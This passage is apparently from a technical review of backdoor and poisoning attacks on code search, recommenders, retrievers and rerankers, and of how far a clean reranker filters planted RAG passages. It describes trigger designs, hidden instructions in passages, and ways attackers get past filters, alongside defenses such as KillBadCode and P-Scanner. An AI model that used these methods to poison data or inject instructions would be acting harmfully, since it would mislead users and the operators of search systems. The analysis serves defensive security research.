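The attack altered 5% to 12% of the training data, depending on how common the target word was. For "file", altering 1.6% of the data instead of 6.2% worsened the average rank from 10% to 32%. Ordinary search quality barely changed, with mean reciprocal rank (MRR) falling from 0.928 to 0.923 on average.

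### What a normalized rank of 11% means

The table converts the average ranks into places in a list.

| Normalized rank | Place among 100 | Place among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (starting point) | 50 | 500 |
| 21% (BadCode, four fragments for "file") | 21 | 210 |
| 11% (BadCode, headline result) | 11 | 110 |
| 4.4% (Wan and colleagues, BiRNN) | 4 | 44 |

To survive a top-five cut, a function needs a normalized rank of at most 5% in a list of 100 or 0.5% in a list of 1,000, so a function at 11% misses the cut in both. Some functions could rank much higher than the average, but Sun and colleagues found that only 1.6% reached the top five.

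For BiRNN, the average rank understates the attack's success. If the list had 1,000 functions, an average of 4.4% would suggest 44th place, yet 73% of the attacked functions reached the top five. The rest must have ranked low enough to raise the average to 4.4%.

BadCode did much better when the function started near the top. From 11th place, it lifted 79% of functions into the top ten and 40% into the top five, compared with 65% and 21% for the logging trigger. This test is closer to a real attack than one that starts from the middle of the list, because a flawed function that does what the developer asked for would probably rank fairly high without any trigger.

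### Whether developers notice

Sun and colleagues gave six computer science students 100 functions, 25 of which contained a trigger, and asked them to find the altered ones. Three students first learned about backdoors in image models and three about backdoors in text models, and each group decided by majority vote. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that had a trigger) and recall (the share of triggers found).

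The group that had learned about text backdoors scored 0.98 on the logging trigger. On BadCode, it scored 0.43 when the attack rotated among five fragments and 0.46 when it used one. The single fragment produced the headline rank of 11%, while rotation reached only 23%, so the best stealth and ranking figures come from different versions of the attack.

The students' reviews would have been a poor defense, since flagging all 100 functions would score 0.40. But the students did better than chance. With the single fragment, they flagged about 18 functions and were right about ten, whereas flagging as many at random would have found four or five. They also knew they were looking for triggers, which a developer in a hurry would not.

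### When the attacker chooses the pairs

In *BadCS*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023) made the attack succeed on CodeBERT too. They started with the function in 500th place and poisoned 10% of the training data. The table compares their method with ordinary poisoning, which adds the trigger's two parts to randomly chosen pairs. The results are for Python and a logging trigger.

| Ranker | Top five, ordinary poisoning | Top five, BadCS | MRR, clean ranker → BadCS |
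|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 0.04% | 99.7% | 0.590 → 0.599 |
| Transformer | 0.02% | 100% | 0.654 → 0.655 |
| CodeBERT | 4.1% | 97.8% | 0.845 → 0.849 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 9.2% | 92.3% | 0.857 → 0.862 |

BadCS succeeded 81% to 100% of the time on Java functions. With CodeBERT, the average normalized rank for Python was 0.22%, or about second place in a list of 1,000.

BadCS makes two changes to ordinary poisoning. The first is to pair each selected query with an almost unrelated function before adding the target word to the query and the trigger to the code. In a genuine pair, the ranker can learn the match from words that appear on both sides, such as "string", and may ignore the trigger. Mismatching the pair removes those cues, so the ranker has to learn the match from the trigger.

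The second change is to the training objective, so the attacker must control training. Qi and colleagues first train a clean ranker and use it as a teacher. The new ranker learns to reproduce the teacher's scores for ordinary queries, which preserves its normal behavior. For queries containing the target word, it learns to give triggered functions 1.5 times the teacher's highest score.

Mismatched pairs, however, work even if the attacker doesn't control training. On BiRNN and Transformer, these pairs alone raised the top-five rate from below 0.2% to between 93% and 100%. Qi and colleagues ran this comparison only on these two weaker rankers. The risk is serious for datasets like CodeSearchNet, because whoever publishes a function also writes its comment, and can therefore create false matches without tampering with anyone else's data. A check for comments that don't fit their code might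 catch them.

With both changes, BadCS needed little poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, BiRNN still put the Python function in the top five 99.5% of the time. The method worked about equally well with rare target words, such as "pyx2obj", and common ones, such as "file".

### Most of these rankers are bi-encoders

The BiRNN and Transformer rankers in Wan and colleagues' study are bi-encoders, and so are all four rankers in *BadCS*, including CodeBERT. The highest success rates therefore come from bi-encoders, the usual design for a first-stage retriever.

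CodeBERT can also work as a cross-encoder, and Wan and colleagues may have used it that way. When they tested a defense, they took separate code vectors from BiRNN and Transformer but used the last layer's output from CodeBERT. Sun and colleagues do not specify how their CodeBERT and CodeT5 rankers process the two texts. They describe code search in general as a comparison of vectors, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that these rankers encode the texts separately. None of the three studies provides clear evidence about cross-encoders.

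### Removing poisoned code before training

Early defenses found few of the poisoned functions. Wan and colleagues tried spectral signatures, a method that flags training examples with unusual internal representations, and caught at most 27% of the poisoned functions. Against BadCode, the same method caught less than 10%, and a method that sorts the representations into two clusters caught less than 17%. Qi and colleagues did better by hiding one word at a time and measuring how much the representation changed. Their defense found 71% to 100% of the triggers in function names, but no logging triggers in CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT.

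Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), including several of the BadCode researchers, present a much better filter, KillBadCode, in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*. It uses a simple statistical model of code, trained on a few clean functions. The filter deletes each word or symbol in turn and checks whether the rest of the function becomes more predictable. A single function contains many harmless oddities, so KillBadCode adds up the improvement for each word across the whole dataset. A trigger stands out because it is odd in thousands of functions. The filter then removes every function that contains a suspicious word.

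Sun, Chen and colleagues tested KillBadCode on 20 combinations of attack and task, including the BadCode attack on code search. It found all the poisoned samples and wrongly removed 8.3% of the clean ones on average. A ranker trained on the remaining data would have no trigger to learn, but it would also have fewer useful examples.

Attackers can respond by choosing triggers that look more natural. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that simple tools already defeat the older triggers, since renaming all variables removes BadCode's fragments and standard code analysis finds lines that never run. Renaming would hurt search results, however, because names help the ranker match code to queries. Ye and colleagues instead hide the trigger in programming style, for example by writing a "while" loop where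 most people write a "for" loop. In models that classify or generate code, this attack often succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Filtering a search dataset also cannot remove a backdoor from the model a developer starts with. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* describes a poisoning attack on encoders such as CodeBERT that affects developers who later train the encoders on clean data.

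### Fake users who teach a recommender a trigger

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* describes BadRec, an attack that combines click poisoning with a backdoor. BadRec targets a recommender built on a language model. The recommender receives the titles of items a user has chosen before and a list of candidates, and picks the candidate the user will probably choose next.

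The attacker adds a trigger to the titles of several items and creates fake users. Each fake user has an ordinary history, either random clicks or a copy of another user's, followed by an interaction with a triggered item. The log then contains many users with different tastes who all chose an item with the same trigger in its title. After training on this log, the recommender picks items with the trigger regardless of the user's history. The fake user's choice serves as the label, so no annotator is involved.

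The main experiments used music, film and game data with LLaRA, a recommender that combines titles with learned item vectors. One percent of the training examples were fake. The table shows how often LLaRA chose a triggered item after the attack and after a defense called P-Scanner, across the three datasets and two ways of placing the trigger.

| Trigger in the title | Chosen after the attack | Chosen after P-Scanner |
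|---|---|---|
| Characters ("U+0D2E") | 96–100% | 0–0.1% |
| Word ("Ethereal") | 98–100% | 15–52% |
| Sentence ("Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace") | 98–100% | 0–9% |

A clean recommender chose the same items at most 7% of the time. The backdoor did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of ordinary recommendations, and in most cases slightly increased it. The percentages for music and films appear to come from only 122 and 95 test cases, but the effect is far too large to be chance. A second recommender, TALLRec, learned the trigger from a single poisoned example in a training set of 16.

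The trigger is in the item alone, so it works for every user and needs no particular query. It also still works after the items that the fake users clicked are gone. Once the recommender has learned the trigger, a seller can add it to a new product's title and benefit immediately, without more fake clicks. The study suggests that a dishonest employee could plant such a trigger and sell it to merchants.

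An outsider would need to edit some titles before training and supply enough fake users. Each fake user contributes one training example, so poisoning 1% of a million examples would take about 10,000 fake users. Like the *BadJudge* test, this test started with a triggered item already among the candidates.

P-Scanner is a language model trained to recognize titles that contain something out of place. A second language model generates triggers for this training and is rewarded when P-Scanner misses them. Once trained, P-Scanner removes suspicious items from the candidate list. It has trouble detecting single-word triggers because a word like "Ethereal" could easily belong in the title of a song or a game. It also removes some legitimate items. In one test on music data without triggers, the share of correct first choices fell from 50% to 41%.

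### A fake user as the trigger

In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) attack a recommender that represents users and items as points in a network, with a link for each interaction, and calculates each point's vector from its neighbors. The attacker trains this recommender together with a program that designs a fake user, and later links that one fake user to 20 target items. These links are the trigger, and they move the items' vectors toward those of the users the attacker wants to reach.

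In tests on four datasets, at least 99% of the targeted users saw target items in their top ten, and those items filled 71% to 92% of those ten places on average. The strongest rival method reached 81% to 87% of the targeted users and needed far more fake users. But Li and colleagues' attacker must control training, whereas BadRec's attacker needs only the fabricated log to implant the backdoor.

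The single fake user also harmed ordinary recommendations more than the study's summary suggests. Li and colleagues report a loss of about 5%, which is correct in percentage points, but on the Amazon book data the hit rate (the share of the top 20 recommendations that users had chosen) fell from 0.201 to 0.171, a relative loss of 15%.

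## How attacks on rerankers differ from attacks on first-stage retrievers

The code-search results come mostly from bi-encoders, and how far they apply to rerankers depends on what each component can do. A corrupted retriever can promote any document in the collection, while a corrupted reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives.

### Hiding a true passage and promoting a false one

*LUCid* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users, includes a proof that a reranker cannot recover a relevant passage that the retriever missed. For the same reason, a backdoored reranker cannot promote a false passage that the retriever did not return. The table shows what an attacker who corrupts only one component has to achieve when the retriever returns a hundred candidates and the reranker keeps the top five.

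| | Corrupted retriever, clean reranker | Corrupted reranker, clean retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a true passage | Push it below 100th place in the collection | Push it below fifth place among the candidates |
| Promote a false passage | Get it into the top 100 and past the reranker | Get it past the retriever, then raise it to the top five |
| What the clean component can undo | It can reject the false passage, and restore a true one that is still a candidate | Nothing, because the reranker decides last |

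If a corrupted retriever drops the account of the Tay Bridge disaster from third place to 60th, a good reranker that reads the top 100 passages will put it back at the top, but it cannot do so from 101st place. Many relevant passages are near or beyond this cutoff without any attack. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) trains a retriever for questions that share few words with their answers. In its mathematics task, 87% of the correct documents were in the top 1,000 but only 41% were in the top 100. On such questions, a small drop in rank could hide a passage from the reranker, and the loss would look like an ordinary retrieval failure. A second retriever running alongside the first, such as BM25, might still find the passage.

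### What survives a repair

A reranker computes its scores when the question arrives, so replacing the model removes its backdoor immediately. Replacing a bi-encoder retriever takes more work because the index contains passage vectors from the old model. Vectors from separately trained models are not comparable, so the operator has to encode the whole collection again.

Rebuilding the index with the same retriever doesn't remove the backdoor. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the victim downloads a corrupted retriever and uses it to index a clean collection, and the backdoor still works.

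| Repair | Backdoor in the reranker | Backdoor in the retriever | Planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reranker | Gone | Remains | Remain |
| Replace the retriever and rebuild the index | Remains | Gone | Remain |
| Rebuild the index with the same retriever | Remains | Remains | Remain |
| Delete the planted passages | Remains | Remains | Gone |

An operator who deletes the planted passages but keeps the model is still exposed, because the attacker can add new passages with the same trigger.

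### Only differences between scores matter

A backdoor has to change the order of the passages, and raising their scores doesn't always do that. *RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for training small rankers to imitate large ones, points out that popular ranking losses depend only on score differences such as sᵢ − sⱼ. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither these losses nor the ranking.

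Suppose a reranker receives five passages about the Tay Bridge, including a planted one with a false date, and passes on the top two. The table shows invented scores, with each passage's rank in brackets.

| Passage | No trigger | +4 for every passage | +2 for the planted passage | +3 for the planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The night of 28 December 1879 | 3.5 (1) | 7.5 (1) | 3.5 (1) | 3.5 (1) |
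| McGonagall's poem | 1.8 (2) | 5.8 (2) | 1.8 (2) | 1.8 (3) |
| The court of inquiry | 1.3 (3) | 5.3 (3) | 1.3 (4) | 1.3 (4) |
| Planted passage | −0.6 (4) | 3.4 (4) | 1.4 (3) | 2.4 (2) |
| Traffic on the road bridge | −3.5 (5) | 0.5 (5) | −3.5 (5) | −3.5 (5) |

Adding 4 to every score achieves nothing. Adding 2 to the planted passage alone moves it up a place, but the reader still receives the same two passages. To survive the cut, the planted passage has to overtake the poem in second place, so the trigger must add more than 1.8 − (−0.6) = 2.4. In general, a planted passage that starts below the cut needs a boost b that satisfies

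b > (score of the passage in place K) − (score of the planted passage)

To hide the true account, an attacker must lower its score by more than 3.5 − 1.3 = 2.2, so that it ranks below the court of inquiry passage. An attacker who can only promote passages would instead have to lift two of them above the account.

The required boost differs from question to question, so a backdoor that works when the competing passages are poor may fail when several are good. The same inequality applies to a retriever, with K = 100 and the whole collection competing. One exception is a system that discards every passage below a fixed score, where adding the same amount to all scores could let more passages through.

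### A trigger as a direction in vector space

In a bi-encoder, the trigger has to act through the similarity between two vectors. As a simplification, suppose that a trigger in the question adds a vector u to the question's vector, and a trigger in the passage adds v to the passage's vector. The score is then

(E(q) + u) · (E(d) + v) = E(q) · E(d) + u · v + E(q) · v + u · E(d)

The first term is the normal score. The second, u · v, is the boost when both triggers are present, and the attacker wants it to be large. The third changes a triggered passage's score even for ordinary questions, so a careful attacker keeps it near zero or below. The last changes each ordinary passage's score by a different amount, so a trigger in the question alone can reorder the whole collection. If u points toward the vector of an existing document, that document rises for every triggered question, and the attacker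 doesn't need to plant anything.

A bi-encoder encodes the passage before the question arrives, so the passage vector must already contain any information from the passage that the trigger depends on. A cross-encoder doesn't have this restriction because it reads the question and passage together. It could, for example, learn to promote a passage only when a date in it contradicts one in the question.

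This difference in flexibility has a mathematical basis. Rozonoyer, You and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Ranking*, prove that a bi-encoder whose vectors have n dimensions cannot produce every possible ordering of k documents if

n < ln(k!) / (2 ln k)

For 100 documents, the limit is about 39.5, so vectors need at least 40 dimensions. For a million documents, it is about 464,000, while the largest vectors in research have around 4,096 dimensions, according to *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). The study also tested models on 46 documents and 1,000 simple questions, each with two correct documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the documents and questions together and found the correct documents for every question. The best bi-encoders placed less than 60% of the correct documents in their top two.

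But these limits give little protection against backdoors. An attacker doesn't need every possible ordering, and in the simplified formula a paired trigger takes up only one direction. *In Defense of Dual-Encoders for Neural Ranking* (Menon et al., 2022) shows that bi-encoders with enough dimensions can represent a broad class of scores. It attributes their weaker results on real problems to overfitting, in which the model learns accidental patterns in its training data. A trigger is also a pattern in the training data, but an attacker puts it there deliberately. *BadCS* succeeded on four bi-encoders, which also suggests that vector similarity is not much of an obstacle.

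### Grammar mistakes as a trigger

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*, uses grammatical errors as the trigger. Users get normal results unless they make a mistake, as in "How tall is the actors who plays Hagrid during Harry Potter?", which may return an advertisement for a skirt.

The researchers took 27 types of error from a collection of student essays. They inserted errors into 20% of the training questions and into the correct passage for each, leaving every pair correctly matched. Training pulls the vectors of a matched pair together, so the retriever learned to associate ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. They then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages the retriever searches, or 0.048%, to serve as the attacker's passages.

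The table shows how often at least one of these passages appeared in the results. The accuracy columns show how often a correct passage was in the top five for questions without errors.

| Questions | Accuracy, clean retriever | Accuracy, backdoored retriever | Attacker in top five, no errors | Attacker in top five, with errors | Attacker in top 50, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5% | 67.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% | 46.0% |
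| WebQuestions | 59.5% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 35.3% |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9% | 68.9% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | 70.5% | 71.1% | 0.8% | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| SQuAD | 33.5% | 34.1% | 1.5% | 52.2% | 74.0% |

The top-50 column is the most relevant to a system with a reranker, since it shows how often an attacker's passage would be a candidate for reranking. The experiment did not include a reranker, but a clean one would probably reject many of the planted passages, because most had nothing to do with the question. The main results also omit a clean retriever's scores on ungrammatical questions, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the backdoor and how much from the grammatical errors.

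The attack's success depended heavily on which irrelevant passages were used in training. For WebQuestions, the attacker's top-five rate was 3.5% when each question's irrelevant passages came only from other questions in the same training batch, and 59.9% when they were all "hard negatives", wrong passages that BM25 had ranked highly. Long and colleagues explain that a batch may contain other ungrammatical passages, which training pushes away from the ungrammatical question. This weakens the association between ungrammatical questions and ungrammatical passages. Hard negatives rarely contain errors, so they do little to weaken it. In another test, removing the poisoned passages from the negatives raised the rate from 10.3% to 50.1%.

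Developers often train rerankers on hard negatives too, so this kind of poisoning might work well on them even when the labels are correct. Nobody appears to have tested this. The attack was also less stealthy on the retriever trained only on hard negatives, which returned an attacker's passage in the top five for 14.5% of error-free questions.

Rephrasing each question before retrieval can remove the trigger, but Long and colleagues warn that it may also change the question's meaning.

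### A backdoor that lasts through several searches

A search agent can search again if the first results are useless, which seems to give it some defense. If each search independently had a 90% chance of missing the evidence, three searches would all miss it only 73% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a backdoored retriever and an unmodified agent that received three documents per search. They trained the retriever on 27,500 normal examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones, without changing the document collection. One version promoted low-relevance passages whenever the trigger appeared. Another promoted a single existing document about Pavia Cathedral, regardless of the question. The table shows results for E5, one of two retrievers they tested, on 1,000 questions from each dataset, with the word "author" as the trigger. F1 measures how closely the agent's answer matches the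 wording of the correct answer.

| Attack | Dataset | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the evidence | HotpotQA | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| Hide the evidence | TriviaQA | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Promote one document | HotpotQA | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| Promote one document | TriviaQA | 71.2 | 48.7 |

When the trigger was present, the cathedral document appeared in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of questions. The agent's average number of searches on HotpotQA rose from 2.2 to 3.0 rounds, but this did not restore the answers. The document could fill only one of the three places, so the size of the loss suggests that the trigger also affected the other two. The u · E(d) term in the formula above would have this effect.

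The system attached the user's original question, including the trigger, to every query the agent wrote, so the searches were not independent. An agent that sent only its own queries might drop an artificial trigger such as "##", but would probably keep using "author" in questions about books. Ordinary users can also activate the "author" backdoor by accident. On 90 unmodified questions containing the word, F1 was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retrievers.

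A third version made the agent keep searching. The retriever learned to favor passages that an offline model associated with unfinished searches. At its strongest setting, the attack raised the number of rounds by 78% to 88% and the time per answer by 80% to 126%, and lowered F1 by 24 to 29 points.

The system had no reranker, and Xu and colleagues do not report how far the useful passages fell in the ranking. A clean reranker with a hundred candidates would probably have ranked the cathedral document low, but it could have restored the useful passages only if they were still among the hundred.

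Five more rounds of training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.5 afterward, compared with 25.6 before. In *BadJudge*, by contrast, the same remedy nearly eliminated a backdoor in a language-model judge. One possible reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues' retriever had already learned from similar clean data, which left few errors to correct. Their result makes it less safe to assume that fine-tuning a downloaded reranker will weaken its backdoor. Xu and colleagues also found that attackers can make such backdoors harder for existing detectors to find.

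### Passages that mislead an unmodified reranker

An attacker can also manipulate a ranking without corrupting any model. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in passages. Some were meant to make the reranker choose the passage, and others were meant to redefine relevance. The researchers tested these attacks on pairwise, listwise and setwise reranking. In setwise reranking, the model repeatedly picks the best passage from a small set.

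The table shows how often a passage with an instruction won a comparison it had previously lost, averaged over the attacks and ranking methods. The last two columns show ranking quality when a setwise reranker reordered BM25's top 100 passages. BM25 alone scored 0.506.

| Reranker | Type | Attack success | nDCG@10, no attack | nDCG@10, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | Encoder-decoder | 3% | 0.695 | 0.700 |
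| Gemma-3-4B | Decoder-only | 35% | 0.673 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder-only | 43% | 0.622 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-32B | Decoder-only | 84% | 0.716 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Decoder-only, mixture of experts | 85% | 0.737 | 0.149 |

Larger and more capable decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, were generally easier to manipulate. Under attack, the four decoder-only rerankers in the table did worse than no reranking. The encoder-decoder model's ranking quality did not drop, perhaps because its encoder processes the text in both directions and gives less weight to an instruction at the end. But its 3% figure covers only pairwise and setwise ranking because the model could not produce valid lists.

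The figures for ranking quality exaggerate the threat because Yin and colleagues put instructions into every irrelevant candidate. An attacker would have to know which passages are irrelevant and be able to edit them all, conditions they themselves call unrealistic. The success rates in the first numerical column are better evidence, since only one passage in each comparison contained an instruction.

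Tamber and Lin (2025) studied a different weakness of pointwise rerankers in *Illusions of Relevance*, and tested retrievers and LLM judges for it too. They added the user's question to unrelated passages, or an unrelated sentence to relevant ones. Retrievers ranked the altered passage against the whole collection, and rerankers ranked it against BM25's top 100. The table shows the range of results across five retrievers and four rerankers, and how often GPT-4o rated the passage at least "highly relevant".

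| Change to the passage | Retrievers, top five | Rerankers, top five | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question added once to an unrelated passage | 0–18% | 9–37% | 0% |
| Question added three times | 34–47% | 43–61% | 0% |
| Unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage | 33–66% | 42–74% | 98% |
| Unrelated sentence at the end | 54–84% | 88–97% | 96% |

The table doesn't prove that rerankers are easier to mislead than retrievers, since a passage in the reranker test had only a hundred competitors. The rates for added sentences are high partly because Tamber and Lin started with the passage each model already ranked first, so the altered copy could lose some relevance and remain in the top five. When the sentence was at the end, rerankers ranked the altered copy above all other candidates at most 17% of the time. But an attacker doesn't need to copy an existing passage. When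 GPT-4o wrote relevant passages of about 100 words and the researchers added an unrelated sentence at the start, rerankers put them first 25% to 54% of the time.

Larger models were not consistently safer here either. Flan-T5's resistance to hidden instructions also does not extend to added content, at least in related models. MonoT5, a pointwise reranker with the same encoder-decoder design, placed passages that ended with an unrelated sentence in its top five about 90% of the time.

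These manipulations are fairly crude, but Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, used an optimization method to write natural-sounding text that promotes a chosen item in language-model rankings. An attack on a whole system also has to work against both the retriever and the reranker. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), the attack success rate fell from 92% to 56% when the attacker stopped optimizing passages for the reranker.

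### What a backdoor adds

If an ordinary passage can already mislead a clean reranker, an attacker may not need a backdoor to promote a passage. The trigger in *BadJudge* put planted passages first far more often than the added questions did in Tamber and Lin's tests, but the *BadJudge* reranker was weak and the candidates were different. To measure what the backdoor adds, researchers would have to test clean and backdoored versions of a strong reranker on the same passages and let the attacker optimize the text in both cases, which nobody appears to have done.

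A backdoor probably helps an attacker most when the clean model resists manipulation. Flan-T5 mostly ignored hidden instructions, and repeating the user's question in a passage did not fool GPT-4o, but such resistance may not protect a model trained to respond to a trigger. One trigger can also work for many questions, whereas a passage that repeats the question or imitates a good answer has to match the question's subject. A secret trigger benefits only those who know it, while anyone, including the attacker's competitors, can exploit a weakness in a clean model.

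Backdoors have their clearest advantage over added text in hiding true passages. An attacker who can only add text must get enough passages ranked above the true one to push it out of the top five. A backdoor triggered by a word in the question can lower the true passage's rank directly, without any change to the collection. Xu and colleagues showed this for retrievers, although their attacker used knowledge of the collection to train the backdoor. A reranker could in principle learn the same behavior, for instance by reversing its rankings when the trigger appears.

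To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to corrupt the training data or persuade the victim to install a corrupted model, and loses the backdoor when the victim replaces that model. A misleading passage only has to be in the collection, and it may still work on the new model. A backdoor may therefore not be worth the trouble for an attacker who can already publish passages and wants to promote only one.

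## What the language model ends up reading

A planted passage in the top five does no harm unless the language model repeats its claim. Several recent experiments have followed planted passages through the whole system and scored the final answers. Nearly all of them use a clean reranker and an attacker who can only add passages, so they measure how much protection a clean reranker provides, which a backdoor would remove.

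### A clean reranker as a filter

Yang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three datasets. For every question, they chose a false answer and planted five passages supporting it. The retriever Contriever picked 100 candidate passages, a reranker cut them to five, and a language model answered from those five. An attack counted as a success if the false answer appeared in the first sentence of the reply. The rerankers were two small public cross-encoders, MiniLM and ELECTRA, which the researchers first trained further on 1,000 other questions and clean passages.

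The table shows six existing attacks on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. The language model was Llama3-8B and the reranker was MiniLM. The last two columns give the average number of planted passages among the five that the language model read. These averages are derived from the study's retrieval scores.

| Planted passage | False answers, no reranker | False answers, reranker | Planted passages read, no reranker | Planted passages read, reranker |
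|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer (prompt injection) | 67.2% | 2.4% | 3.8 | 0.004 |
| False text without the question (Disinformation) | 37.0% | 27.6% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Question, then false text (PoisonedRAG, black-box) | 72.6% | 34.8% | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Prefix tuned to the retriever, then false text (PoisonedRAG, white-box) | 44.2% | 15.8% | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Claim that the correct answer is outdated (CorruptRAG-AS) | 85.8% | 3.0% | 4.7 | 0.06 |
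| The same claim in more fluent prose (CorruptRAG-AK) | 85.0% | 27.2% | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The reranker blocked CorruptRAG-AS almost completely. The share of correct answers under that attack rose from 4.2% to 36.6%, close to the 37.4% the system scored with no planted passages.

Even the remaining 3% may not be due to the attack. In the prompt-injection test, only two planted passages reached the model across all 500 questions, yet the study counted 12 successes. On questions from MS MARCO, no planted passage reached the model, and the success rate was still 4.8%. The model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer without seeing a planted passage, so success rates this low can't be distinguished from the rate with no attack.

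### The question added to every passage

The reranker may be only partly responsible for this result. Many attacks put the user's question at the start of the planted passage because this makes retrievers rank it higher, and Tamber and Lin found that it has the same effect on rerankers. Yang and colleagues cancel this advantage by adding the question to all 100 candidates before the reranker scores them, which RAG systems do not normally do.

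Yang and colleagues did not run the same reranker on unaltered candidates, so they cannot separate the effect of this step from that of the reranker. They credit the reranker's further training with the protection, but did not test a reranker without it. PoisonedRAG's drop from 72.6% to 34.8% could therefore be due to the reranker, its training on similar questions, or the added question.

A reranker alone may protect much less. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) planted one passage per question and tested several defenses, including a public cross-encoder, BGE-reranker. With Llama3.1-8B, the reranker reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 49% to 42% on Natural Questions, and did not reduce it at all on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. It reduced the success rate of prompt injection on Natural Questions more, from 82% to 30%.

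However, this was a weak test of reranking because the reranker kept five of only ten candidates. A random choice would keep half of the planted passages, compared with 5% if it kept five of a hundred. Planted passages also face more competition when there are more candidates. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, an attack's success rate fell from 76.4% to 63% as the number of candidates rose from 40 to 100.

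*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of agents with backdoors, added one attacker's passage to BM25's top 100 and checked whether several public rerankers placed it in the top five. The passage reached the top five 99.9% of the time when it contained only relevant information, 66–68% of the time with a crudely appended instruction, and 88–90% of the time when the instruction blended into the text. The test didn't measure the language model's answers, but it suggests that rerankers penalize text that doesn't belong in a relevant passage. They have no way to check whether the passage is true.

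The choice of retriever also affects how often attacks succeed. When Yang and colleagues replaced the retriever Contriever with ANCE, keeping the same reranker and language model, the success rate on HotpotQA rose from 10.4% to 64% for prompt injection and from 10.4% to 46% for CorruptRAG-AS. They do not explain the increase, but ANCE may have retrieved weaker genuine passages for these questions, leaving the planted passages with less competition. An operator therefore cannot assume that a reranker that filters well with one retriever will do so with another.

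### Passages written to suit the reranker

The same study shows that an attacker can easily get past the filter. Yang and colleagues had a language model write false passages in the focused, confident style that rerankers favor, with direct answers to the question. This attack requires no access to the system's models. In a second version, they used the reranker's parameters to find changes in spelling and punctuation that raised each passage's score while altering about 1% of the characters.

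The table shows the share of false answers with MiniLM and Llama3-8B.

| Dataset | Best earlier attack, five passages | Suitable style, five passages | Style and small edits, five passages | Style and small edits, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% | 58.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.2% | 40.6% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| HotpotQA | 35.0% | 73.2% | 72.8% | Not reported |

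On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, one of the new passages did more harm than five of any earlier kind. The edits also worked on a reranker the attacker had not studied. Passages edited for MiniLM produced false answers to 65.8% of HotpotQA questions when the system used ELECTRA as its reranker instead.

These attacks may be easier to detect than the study suggests. Yang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter could not reliably tell the planted passages from genuine ones, but they tested only the version without edits. In their example of an edited passage, "army" becomes "rmy" and "Chalons" becomes "Chal1ns". A spelling check might catch such passages, or at least undo the edits before the reranker reads them. The attacker could still use the unedited version, which needs no access and was nearly as effective on Natural Questions.

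### Chunking and reranking together

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* reports an even larger drop for the older attacks. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG succeeded 88.2% of the time in a system with only a retriever, and 13.3% of the time in one that also used chunking and reranking. Results were similar with five other language models. An attack designed for the longer pipeline kept a success rate of about 92%.

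Chunking means splitting documents into short pieces and searching the pieces. The study used pieces of 128 to 512 characters, very roughly 20 to 80 words. If a planted document starts with the question and continues with a false claim, chunking may separate the two. With 128-character pieces, the best piece of a typical PoisonedRAG document was only 32% as similar to the question as the whole document was. Many pieces may therefore have failed at retrieval, before reaching a reranker.

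This probably explains part of the difference from Yang and colleagues' result, where PoisonedRAG still reached 34.8% after reranking. But the main comparison adds both chunking and reranking, so it doesn't isolate reranking's share of the fall from 88.2% to 13.3%.

There are two reasons for some caution about the exact figures. In the retriever-only system, GPT-4o gave the correct answer 32.6% of the time and the false answer 88.2% of the time. These add up to about 121%, so at least a fifth of the replies must have counted as both, presumably because they mentioned both answers. The study also gives inconsistent figures for the effect of removing the part of its attack that keeps each piece coherent. The text reports a drop of 19 percentage points, but the table shows a fall from 92% to 43%. Both studies still find that a longer pipeline defeats most copies of the older passages, and that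 an attacker who plans for it can recover.

### How many false passages, and in what order

A planted passage must get into the candidate set, survive the cut and persuade the language model. The last step is easiest to estimate when the model reads only one passage, a case Yang and colleagues included. On Natural Questions, a planted passage in the suitable style ranked first for about 43% of questions, and the model gave the false answer to 40% of all questions. Across three datasets and both versions of the attack, there were 84–93% as many false answers as planted passages in first place. The true adoption rate is slightly lower, since the model gives some of these false answers even without the planted passage.

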